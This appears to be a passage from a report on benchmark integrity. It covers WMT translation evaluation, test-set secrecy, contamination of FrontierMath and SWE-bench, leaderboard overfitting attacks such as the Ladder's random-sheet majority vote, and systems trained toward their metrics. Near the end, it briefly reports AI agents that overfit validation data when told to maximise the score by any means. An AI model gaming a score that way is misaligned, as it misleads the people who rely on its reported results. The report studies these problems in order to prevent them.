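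The judges may have undervalued some human translations. In the official ranking for Serbian, the human translation came sixth. A researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents, noting both errors and especially idiomatic passages. In this re-marking, the human translation was about as good as those by GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had placed second and third, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly better.

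The Maasai reference translation was a poor standard for judging systems. WMT25's automatic ranking for that language relied entirely on chrF++, a metric that counts the character and word sequences an output shares with the reference. Human judges later gave the reference 9.6 out of 100. They ranked Gemini first, with 9.8, although at least seven systems had scored higher than Gemini on chrF++. The judges' scores are also unreliable, since the four Maasai annotators agreed very little.

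References are more useful where the human translation is clearly the best. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 in the results table and Gemini scored 77.6, a lead of about ten points (the lead is given as 20 in the paper's text). But good references are expensive. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to start from machine output and left many language pairs without a human reference. An edited machine translation is likely to keep some of the original system's wording, which could favour that system when a metric compares outputs with the reference.

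In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had machines do nearly all the work of making reference translations. Seven models translated 3,277 WMT26 documents, automatic metrics chose one translation of each, and GPT-5.5, one of the seven, repaired some weak choices. At first, the metrics sometimes preferred fluent text in the wrong language. For 51 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, they chose a Russian translation. Penalizing the wrong language solved this. In the later human evaluation, the machine-made references matched the strongest systems where the method had kept a translation from a leading model. In other cases they scored up to 17 points lower, so a metric using them would compare the best systems with a noticeably worse translation.

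### Four degrees of secrecy

Organisers can protect a test set in four main ways, which differ in who can still see the items.

| Protection | Who can see the questions | Who can see the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions, hidden answers | Everyone, once the test opens | Organisers and translators, until they publish the answers |
| Scoring server | Everyone | Whoever runs the server |
| Software run by the organisers | Organisers, and any outside service the software contacts | Organisers |
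| Fully private set | Item writers, owners, and the provider of any closed model tested | Item writers, owners, and anyone they give access |

WMT25 used public questions with hidden answers. In *Blindset released (General MT, Multilingual Instuction)*, Kocmi (2025) sent a public mailing list the link to download the questions about two weeks before outputs were due. In that time, a team could have paid people to correct its translations. The four main English domains came to about 37,000 words, which a few translators could manage. In the constrained track, anyone who suspected this could run the released model and compare its output with the team's entry, but closed systems can't be checked this way.

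The protection was also short-lived. By August 2025, Kocmi and colleagues had made the references and all the systems' outputs public. WMT (2026) explicitly lets entrants train on test sets from earlier years in its model compression task, where teams try to shrink a language model without making it translate worse. A 2026 system's good score on WMT25 is therefore weak evidence of skill.

*North Small Translate* (2026) deals with this by testing a new translation model on WMT26, which came out after the model was finished. The model therefore can't have been trained on the published test, but someone could still have seen the test before its release, and the model's developer, Cohere, employs WMT's lead organiser.

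With a scoring server, entrants upload their outputs and get back a score, and the answers can stay secret for years. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018, worked this way. But anyone who has the questions can work out answers by hand, and entrants can gradually learn about the hidden answers by submitting repeatedly and comparing scores.

Entrants can instead submit their software, so that they never see the questions. TIRA, a platform that German researchers built for shared tasks, runs entrants' programs on hidden data without internet access. This is the best protection for a test that organisers want to reuse, but it suits only teams willing to hand over a working system, and companies that sell access to closed models usually aren't willing.

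Submitting software does not by itself keep a test secret. In the WMT26 compression task, teams submitted complete systems, and the organisers ran them all on the same type of graphics processor. The test texts came from the general translation task, and WMT released them on 18 June, almost four weeks before the compression deadline of 15 July. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) calls the test sets blind because the references were still unpublished. Running the software let the organisers measure speed and memory use fairly, but a team could have tuned its system to the published texts.

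With a fully private test set, the owner keeps both the questions and answers secret and runs the tests. That works well for models the owner can run on its own computers, but most leading models are closed, so the owner can't run them that way.

### What the provider of a closed model can see

A closed model runs on its provider's computers, so an organiser has to send each test question there as readable text, which the provider can record. The provider does not receive the reference answer, but its staff could work one out, or the question could end up in training data. Providers may promise not to train on customers' prompts, or to delete them once the model has answered ("zero data retention"), but outsiders cannot easily check either promise. A benchmark's prompts may also be easy to find in the logs. For example, the research group Epoch AI publishes the instructions it puts around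 every problem in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics, which a provider could search for.

First Proof allowed trials on commercial models only with zero data retention, so its organisers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms, out of the trials. They included it in the real test, between 28 May and 1 June, and OpenAI received all ten problems. By then this mattered little, because First Proof was about to publish the problems on 10 June and did not plan to use them again.

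ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on visual puzzles, keeps two hidden sets of puzzles so that it can reuse them. Each set had 120 puzzles in the 2025 version of its test. It runs commercial models on the semi-private set and accepts that their providers may see the puzzles. It reserves the private set for a contest in which entrants' programs run offline. Unlike a contest score, a company's score on the semi-private set therefore requires some trust in the company. The drawback is that ARC Prize never tests the best-known models on the private set, which is better protected.

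### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A funder may have far more access than a provider. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owns them and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, which are held out, OpenAI was to receive only the problem statements. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. According to a statement discussed in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Even if a developer keeps such a promise, it can use the solutions to see which version of a model does best before releasing it.

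A holdout gives outsiders some evidence of whether a developer's access to the other solutions helped its model. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, five of them in the holdout. That is a quarter of the held-out problems and about a tenth of the rest. If access had given the model an unfair advantage, it would have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, although eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

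Two scores on a private benchmark may come from different items. OpenAI's own published FrontierMath results for its o3 model differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch used a later set of 290.

### Detecting contamination

One way to look for contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM-8K, the school mathematics test. Their version, GSM1k, had about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on it, and scores tended to fall further for models that could more readily reproduce GSM-8K problems. Scores for the leading models of the time barely fell. The method works only if the two tests are equally hard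 and the new one hasn't leaked as well.

More recently, OpenAI looked directly for memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it helped create in 2024. Each task describes a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects. A system has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. The original fixes are public, in code that many companies use for training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out what they remembered. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fix, another model checked the cases of strong contamination to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text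 for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI does not say what share of tasks was affected, so the size of the effect on scores is unclear.

OpenAI also found that many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 struggled with. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A system that solved every task except these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Further progress would have depended increasingly on passing faulty tests, which is easier for a system that has memorized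 the original fix.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI has a stake in this advice because it competes on such benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended the public part of a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. Those tasks are public too, so memorisation could increase as new models train on them.

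### Wrong answers that outsiders cannot find

Keeping test problems secret also makes errors harder to find. FrontierMath has published only 12 of its problems, so outside mathematicians cannot notice wrong answers in most of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, about a year and a half after announcing the benchmark.

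Scores rose after the correction but the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts, cited in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This makes sense because a wrong answer key marks down every system that answers correctly. The errors therefore did more harm to claims about how much mathematics AI could do than to claims that one model was better than another.

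Publishing items does not guarantee that someone will find the errors. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, and three experts had reviewed each task before release, yet OpenAI did not audit it until a year and a half later. Still, anyone could have done that audit, whereas only Epoch and those it gave access could have checked most of FrontierMath.

Organisers can get much of the benefit of both approaches by keeping a test secret until they have used it and then publishing everything. WMT does this every year. First Proof also does it, and had an expert referee check each human solution before the test. The drawback is that organisers must write a new test each time. For tests that stay in use, OpenAI recommends having experts write the items privately and protecting any posted files with a password. It also recommends canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that developers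 can search for to keep a test out of their training data, though they work only if developers filter for them.

In some fields, organisers don't need secret answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove a version of the problem written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. There is no answer key to leak or get wrong, although a person could still mistranslate a problem into Lean. Once someone publishes a proof, that problem is no longer a clean test for models trained afterwards.

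## Limiting repeated use of the same test set

Teams can learn about a test set's secret answers from their scores. If a team changes one answer in its submission and the score goes up, the new answer is right. Most attempts reveal much less, but the information accumulates, and the team may end up with a system that suits that test set better than it suits the task. Even a team that ignores its earlier scores gains from repeated attempts if it can report its best score.

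### Reporting the best of several versions

Best-of-k selection means scoring k versions of a system and reporting only the highest score. This inflates results because every test score depends partly on luck. The same system would have scored slightly higher or lower on a different sample of questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a system that answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.26 percentage points at 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions.

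Suppose a team scores 20 versions, all exactly 80% accurate. Some will score above 80% and some below, and the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, so the team would report about 82.4%. The table gives the expected excess for other numbers of versions in the same example.

| Versions scored | Excess in standard errors, unrelated scores | Excess in points, unrelated scores | Excess in points, correlation of 0.6 |
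|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Most of the excess comes from the first ten versions. Scoring 1,000 versions would raise it only to about 4.1 points. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the excess.

The last column is more realistic because similar systems tend to get the same questions right. If a test is easy for one of them, it is probably easy for all, and choosing among them gains nothing from that shared luck. When the scores have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes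 were unrelated. That implies a correlation of about 0.6. Versions of a single system are probably even more alike.

In practice the versions also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is often a good choice. Its score is still likely to be too high, but the team can correct this by testing that version once on fresh questions.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five tasks to measure how much tuning on the test set raises reported accuracy. They tried 30 random combinations of training settings at a time and picked the best twice, once by score on separate validation data and once by score on the test set. Picking by test score raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images, and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples.

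The rankings hardly changed when every model had this advantage. Only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and both pairs were practically tied. When only one model had the advantage, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. Extra attempts therefore distort a ranking most when some entrants get more than others. A company gains the same kind of advantage when it tests several private variants on Arena and publishes only the best.

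### Learning from earlier scores

In these examples, the team could have chosen all its versions before seeing any scores. Adaptive overfitting occurs when a team uses its earlier scores to design the next attempt, and it can inflate a score much faster.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated this with a simulated contest of 12,000 yes-or-no questions. The correct answers were random, so no system could really do better than 50%. The public leaderboard used 4,000 of the questions. An attacker submits many sheets of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and combines the rest by taking the majority answer to each question. Each remaining sheet matches the hidden leaderboard answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet scores well above 50% on the leaderboard but only about 50% on the other 8,000 questions.

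By a rough calculation, 400 random sheets would give the combined sheet a public score of about 57%, while the best single sheet would score about 52%. With k submissions and n questions, the excess from combining sheets grows in proportion to √(k/n), while the excess from picking the best one grows only with √((log k)/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the excess from combining by ten and the excess from picking the best by about 1.4.

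Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the errors in the published scores are no larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. For 4,000 questions, that is about 1.6 percentage points. The contest website Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, which introduced much smaller errors than that.

### The Ladder

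Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Their scores are error rates, so lower is better.

1. The organiser chooses a step size, for example one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the published best by more than the step size, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
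4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best, and the entrant learns only that the attempt brought no clear improvement.

With a step of one point, an entrant's error rate can fall at most about 100 times, so even a million submissions yield only about 100 informative answers. In the attack with random sheets, nearly all the sheets produce no new score, so the attacker has very few to combine.

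Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the published best is very likely to be within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true error rate of the best submission so far, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. With 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by only about 11%, while the possible error under ordinary scoring grows tenfold. But the bound is too loose to predict the actual error. For 100 submissions and 4,000 questions, it is about 15 points before multiplying by the constant.

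The Ladder also has a version that sets the step size automatically, based on how much the new submission and the previous best differ from question to question. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's, with only a few small swaps in the top ten. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but doesn't measure how much it helps when entrants try to game the leaderboard.

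With the Ladder, a team that makes a small but real improvement gets no confirmation of it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the test set is small.

The Ladder's guarantee also assumes that entrants have a single score to improve. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards that report several scores, such as one per task. A submission with a poor average may still be the best for some mix of tasks, so many more submissions receive informative feedback. They prove that the test set may then have to be far larger, and that the number of scores needed to cause this grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

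They also simulated attacks using stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly sent each prompt to one of two existing models, and then combined the successful routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed scores for each task, the combined router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

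Requiring a clear improvement helped in both cases. On the HELM Capabilities benchmark, a margin of half a point cut the rate of false winners from 93% to 67% with task scores and from 56% to 8% with overall scores. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions per benchmark, far more than most organisers would allow.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a program for checking many ideas against the same hidden data. It scores each idea on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it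 stops answering when the budget runs out.

A simulation showed the danger of ordinary reuse. It used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated researcher kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored more than 63% on the hidden data, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

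The method lets a researcher ask a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting. It suits a laboratory's own development work better than most public contests, because entrants often submit only their answers to the test and the organiser has no training score to compare with the test score. A language model trained on text from across the web may also have no training data that resembles the test.

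### ImageNet and Kaggle, 2015 to 2019

Organisers have had some reason to worry about entrants overusing a test set. The ImageNet contest allowed two submissions a week to its test server. In a statement to entrants, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these submissions in five days in March.

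The organisers explained that the extra attempts let the team pick the best of many similar systems and use the test data to decide what to work on next. They called the first advantage "small but potentially significant", said the results might not be comparable with other teams', and asked the team not to enter for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu later dismissed its lead scientist, Ren Wu, as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Wu denied breaking any rules, according to AIwire (2015).

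Researchers had been tuning systems to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for years, so some of the reported progress might not have been real. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the original source, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them.

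Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. This is evidence against adaptive overfitting as the cause of the drop, because newer models should then have lost more, since their developers had had more time to tune them to the old test.

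Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the images that workers had recognised most consistently, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found a bias in how Recht's team matched the new images to the old ones, which supports this explanation. The experiment cannot rule out adaptive overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount, but such overfitting would not have changed the ranking.

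Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores during the contest, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

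Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Even among the top tenth of submissions, overfitting typically lowered scores by less than one point. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had not split its data randomly, one had data from only seven people, and the others had very small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, and they question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable.

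Two features of the competitions weaken the study as evidence against such limits. Kaggle already restricted how often people could submit, so the results do not show what would happen without a cap. Entrants also knew that the private score would decide the winner, so they had a reason not to overfit the public one, unlike a company that publishes its score on a permanent public test.

Small score differences can also matter a great deal to competitors. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its system semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth on the private leaderboard.

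### Why the worst case rarely happened

Honest researchers try methods they expect to work, rather than combining random answers by majority vote, and these methods tend to make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues calculate that even without this similarity, someone could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and have a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. This assumes nobody used earlier scores to design the models. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many models.

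Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. Researchers who only pay attention to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. The number of possible answers may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that hidden labels are harder to exploit when there are many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

More recently, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus improve machine-learning models on eight datasets. Each agent repeatedly changed the training code, trained a model and saw its score on validation data, for up to several hundred rounds. The scores stayed close to those on separate data that the agents never saw. The agents did just as well or slightly better when the researchers told them only whether each attempt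 had improved on the best so far.

The agents' methods were also easy to summarise. A fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens (about two dozen words) came within 5% of the original result in 38 of 41 cases. A description this short can hold a general training recipe but few details about individual validation examples.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than that on unseen data. Fresh agents given only a short description could not reproduce these gains.

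These results are reassuring about ordinary development on large test sets, but language-model leaderboards often have far fewer items. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks. On a test of that size, the best of 20 unrelated versions, all with 80% accuracy, would score about 3.3 points too high. Many of these leaderboards also report separate scores by task, which makes the attack described by Allouah and Duchi possible. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

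### Choosing a safeguard

A cap on submissions takes little effort and is easy to explain. ALTA (2024), a language-technology contest, let each person make 100 submissions during development and then allowed each team three on a separate test set. Overfitting the development data would therefore not have helped a team in the final ranking. If a team submitted three equally good, unrelated versions to the test set, the best score would on average be 0.85 standard errors too high, or about 1.1 points in the example with 1,000 questions. After the deadline, ALTA allowed up to 999 unofficial submissions on the test set, so scores from that phase are less trustworthy than official ones.

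Submission caps fail if a team can open extra accounts, as happened at ImageNet. Organisers therefore need to register teams rather than email addresses and check for suspicious patterns. They should also give every team the same limit, since unequal numbers of attempts can change the ranking.

A competition can give teams feedback through a public score and choose the winner by a private score computed on different data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that Kaggle's public scores are inflated almost by design, because the site shows each entrant's highest one. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests and compares their results with the private leaderboards, because its developers found that people had sometimes overfitted to the public ones.

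The private part of a test set has to be large enough to give a clear result. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a check on a search leaderboard that used 5,793 public queries but only 45 private ones. The system that ranked first on the public queries came third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the measure. With so few private queries, the drop could be due to overfitting or chance.

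Requiring teams to name a primary submission stops them from waiting for the final results and then choosing their best submission. But at WMT25, teams made nearly three submissions each on average and could use the automatic scores on the submission site to choose their primary one. This matters most for the language pairs without human judges, where the official ranking was also based on automatic scores.

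None of these rules removes luck from the winning score. If 20 equally good teams each submit once, the top score will still be well above the winner's true level, for the same reason as when one team tries 20 versions. To get an accurate score for the winning system, an organiser has to test it again on new items.

A new test set each year, as at WMT, gives the strongest protection, because nobody can learn the new answers from earlier years' scores. But it is expensive and makes scores hard to compare between years. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and reusing each one as validation data after its round. Standing leaderboards could do the same by holding back a large private set, scoring each released system on it once, and replacing it on a fixed schedule.

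## Giving systems equal conditions and scoring them

Even when no team has seen the test set, systems may differ in size, in the instructions they receive and in how much computing they use for each answer. Leaderboards usually show little of this. WMT25 published most of its settings, so readers can check how equal the test conditions were and how much the ranking depended on the scoring method.

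### A separate track for small open models

At WMT25, systems in the constrained track, which had to be open and smaller than 20 billion parameters, competed only with one another, while unconstrained systems competed with everyone. Small teams could therefore win the constrained track without beating unconstrained systems such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters, was the best constrained system for ten language pairs.

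The size limit covered only the finished model. A team could train its small model on translations by a much larger one, and neither track restricted training data. The rules also did not limit how much computation a system used for each translation. Eleven teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a system writes many candidate translations and keeps the one that agrees best with the others according to a metric. A small model that writes dozens of candidates may use more computation than a large model that writes one.

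For 2026, WMT specified how to count parameters. A team that combines several models must add up their sizes, and a team that uses a mixture-of-experts model must count all its parameters, even though the model uses only some of them at a time. For example, *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes a translation model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion at a time. It takes little compute to run, but it would be too large for the constrained track.

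### One prompt, different settings

Kocmi and colleagues used one script to collect translations from the language models they added. The script gave each model a plain instruction without sample translations and asked it to translate a whole document at once. If a model ran out of space or lost the paragraph breaks, the script sent it the paragraphs one at a time.

A model may do worse with a generic prompt than with the kind its developers used in training. The results tables mark TowerPlus and EuroLLM for this reason. Entrants, however, could adjust their own prompts for as long as they liked, so if an entrant's system beats the model it started from, better prompting may be part of the reason. An organiser could measure this by running each model with both the generic prompt and its developers' own.

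The models also differed in how often they managed a whole document and in how much text they generated.

| Model | Share translated as whole documents | Output in millions of tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 16.4 | $250.80 |
| Claude 4 | 67.5% | 3.5 | $60.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 3.5 | $31.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2% | 2.8 | $6.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.6% | 3.4 | $2.50 |
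| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 3.1 | $1.20 |
| CommandR7B | 49.3% | 3.9 | $0.70 |

Gemini's output is large because it used reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before it answered. The organisers set no limit on Gemini's reasoning, and Kocmi and colleagues say this multiplied its output by 6.6. They say it is unclear how much reasoning contributed to Gemini's results. The organisers turned reasoning off for Qwen3-235B to avoid errors while collecting its translations.

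Later tests suggest that reasoning improves translation scores. Tencent's team ran ten newer models on the WMT26 texts with reasoning on and off, and all ten scored higher with it on. When the AI model GPT-OSS-120B scored the translations, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 points out of 100. These are automatic scores, so they do not show how much Qwen3-235B would have gained from human judges in 2025. But from English into Russian, three more points would have put it ahead of both UvA-MT and the human translation.

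Equal conditions can mean the same settings for every system or the best settings for each. WMT25 mixed the two by giving all the added models the same prompt but allowing one of them unlimited reasoning. Either approach is defensible if readers can see the cost of running each system next to its score.

Entrants could also use different inputs for the speech texts, working from either the video or the faulty automatic transcript. The human judges watched the video, but the metrics were computed from the transcript. A system that used the video to avoid a transcription error could therefore score lower on the metrics because its output didn't match the transcript.

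### How AutoRank combines five metrics

AutoRank is the automatic score that WMT25 used to decide which systems people would judge. For most language pairs it combines five metrics. Two are the AI judges GPT-4.1 and Command A. The other three are smaller models trained to predict human scores. Two of these, MetricX and XCOMET, compare the output with a human translation if there is one, and the third, CometKiwi, uses only the source text. The organisers calculate AutoRank in four steps:

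1. They average each metric's scores for a system over all paragraphs.
2. For each metric, they subtract the median system's score and divide by the gap between the best system and the one a quarter of the way up from the bottom.
3. They average the five results, giving each metric equal weight.
4. They rescale the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems in the table.

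The second step prevents one very bad system from pushing all the other scores close together at the top of the scale. The final number, AutoRank, reflects how far apart the systems' scores are, so it can differ from a system's place in the ranking. In the preliminary table for Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 had an AutoRank of 6.5 but was tenth of 37.

Combining metrics helps if they make different mistakes, but in Egyptian Arabic the three trained metrics made the same one. All three ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first or joint first, while both AI judges ranked it seventh. The AI judges' prompt named the target language, which CometKiwi-type metrics usually do not take into account. GPT-4.1's top five systems were also the top five machine systems in the human scoring, in a slightly different order. For this language pair, one AI judge alone would have done better than the combination.

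The human evaluation reserved eight of its 18 or so places for constrained systems. In Egyptian Arabic, this rule admitted IRB-MT, which uses a 12-billion-parameter model called Gemma 3. IRB-MT was only 22nd in the automatic ranking, too low to qualify otherwise, but human judges put it seventh, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT and the other systems that led the automatic ranking. The larger Gemma 3 model and Qwen3-235B were slightly above IRB-MT in the automatic ranking, but nobody judged them, so that ranking may have underrated them too.

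### Where people and metrics disagreed

For most languages, the human judges marked each error as minor or major before they scored a passage, a step meant to make the scores more consistent. For English into Korean and Japanese into Chinese, professional translators also classified each error, and a formula turned the errors into a score. A system's result is its average score over all passages.

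Shy-hunyuan-MT led AutoRank in every language pair with human judges except English into Bhojpuri. The judges ranked it much lower in some languages, where it shared places 8–12 from English into Japanese and 11–16 into Egyptian Arabic. It was still a strong system, coming second into Czech and Russian and sharing the top places into Korean and Italian with much larger models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system by human judgment. Counting only machine systems, Kocmi and colleagues place it in the top cluster, the leading group of systems, in 14 of 16 language pairs. In four of those 14, including Japanese and Icelandic, a human translation ranked above it. It missed the top cluster in Egyptian Arabic, where it came fourth, and in Chinese, where it shared places 6–11 and Algharb, a system with 14 billion parameters, came first.

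Readers should treat a high rank with caution in the language pairs without human judges, especially if a system's developers trained it on metrics similar to those used for scoring.

### Training toward the metric

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used metrics as a reward in training. In this kind of training, a system writes several translations of a text, a program scores them, and the system is adjusted to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rewards came from a larger version of XCOMET and from an AI judge that used the same scoring method as AutoRank's judge but ran on DeepSeek-V3. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this training as a possible reason for the gap between the system's automatic and human results.

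Cohere's two systems allow a closer comparison. CommandA-WMT is a version of Command A that the company tuned for the contest, and it also used minimum Bayes risk decoding. In Egyptian Arabic, the tuned version had the better AutoRank, a metric-based score where lower is better, at 4.1 against 8.6. But human judges gave it 34.6 and the original 74.0. The tuning did help from English into Czech, where it raised the human score from 76.4 to 82.6.

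For WMT26, Cohere entered a newer system, *North Small Translate*. Its developers used an AI judge to select training examples and to provide the reward in one training step. That step made a few less common languages worse because the judge was weak in them, so the developers added another step to fix this. In their own comparison, the finished system scores 83.6 with an AI judge and DeepL scores 81.4. On XCOMET, DeepL leads by 81.8 to 80.6. The two metrics used different test sets, and the first set included special instructions that may have been harder for DeepL. Still, Cohere's system looks best on the type of metric its developers used to train it.

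Older metrics are also poor at picking the best translation of a particular text. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested how well metrics reproduced the order of human scores for eight WMT25 translations of each text. From English into Chinese, the best older metric ordered only about five more pairs in every hundred correctly than incorrectly. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared two translations at a time, the difference was 22. From English into Russian, the differences were about nine and 31. No metric could have matched these human scores closely, because the people who gave them often disagreed.

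Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the best of 16 candidate translations for each text in their WMT26 entry. This is a sensible way to improve translations, but it would make any ranking by a similar AI judge less trustworthy.

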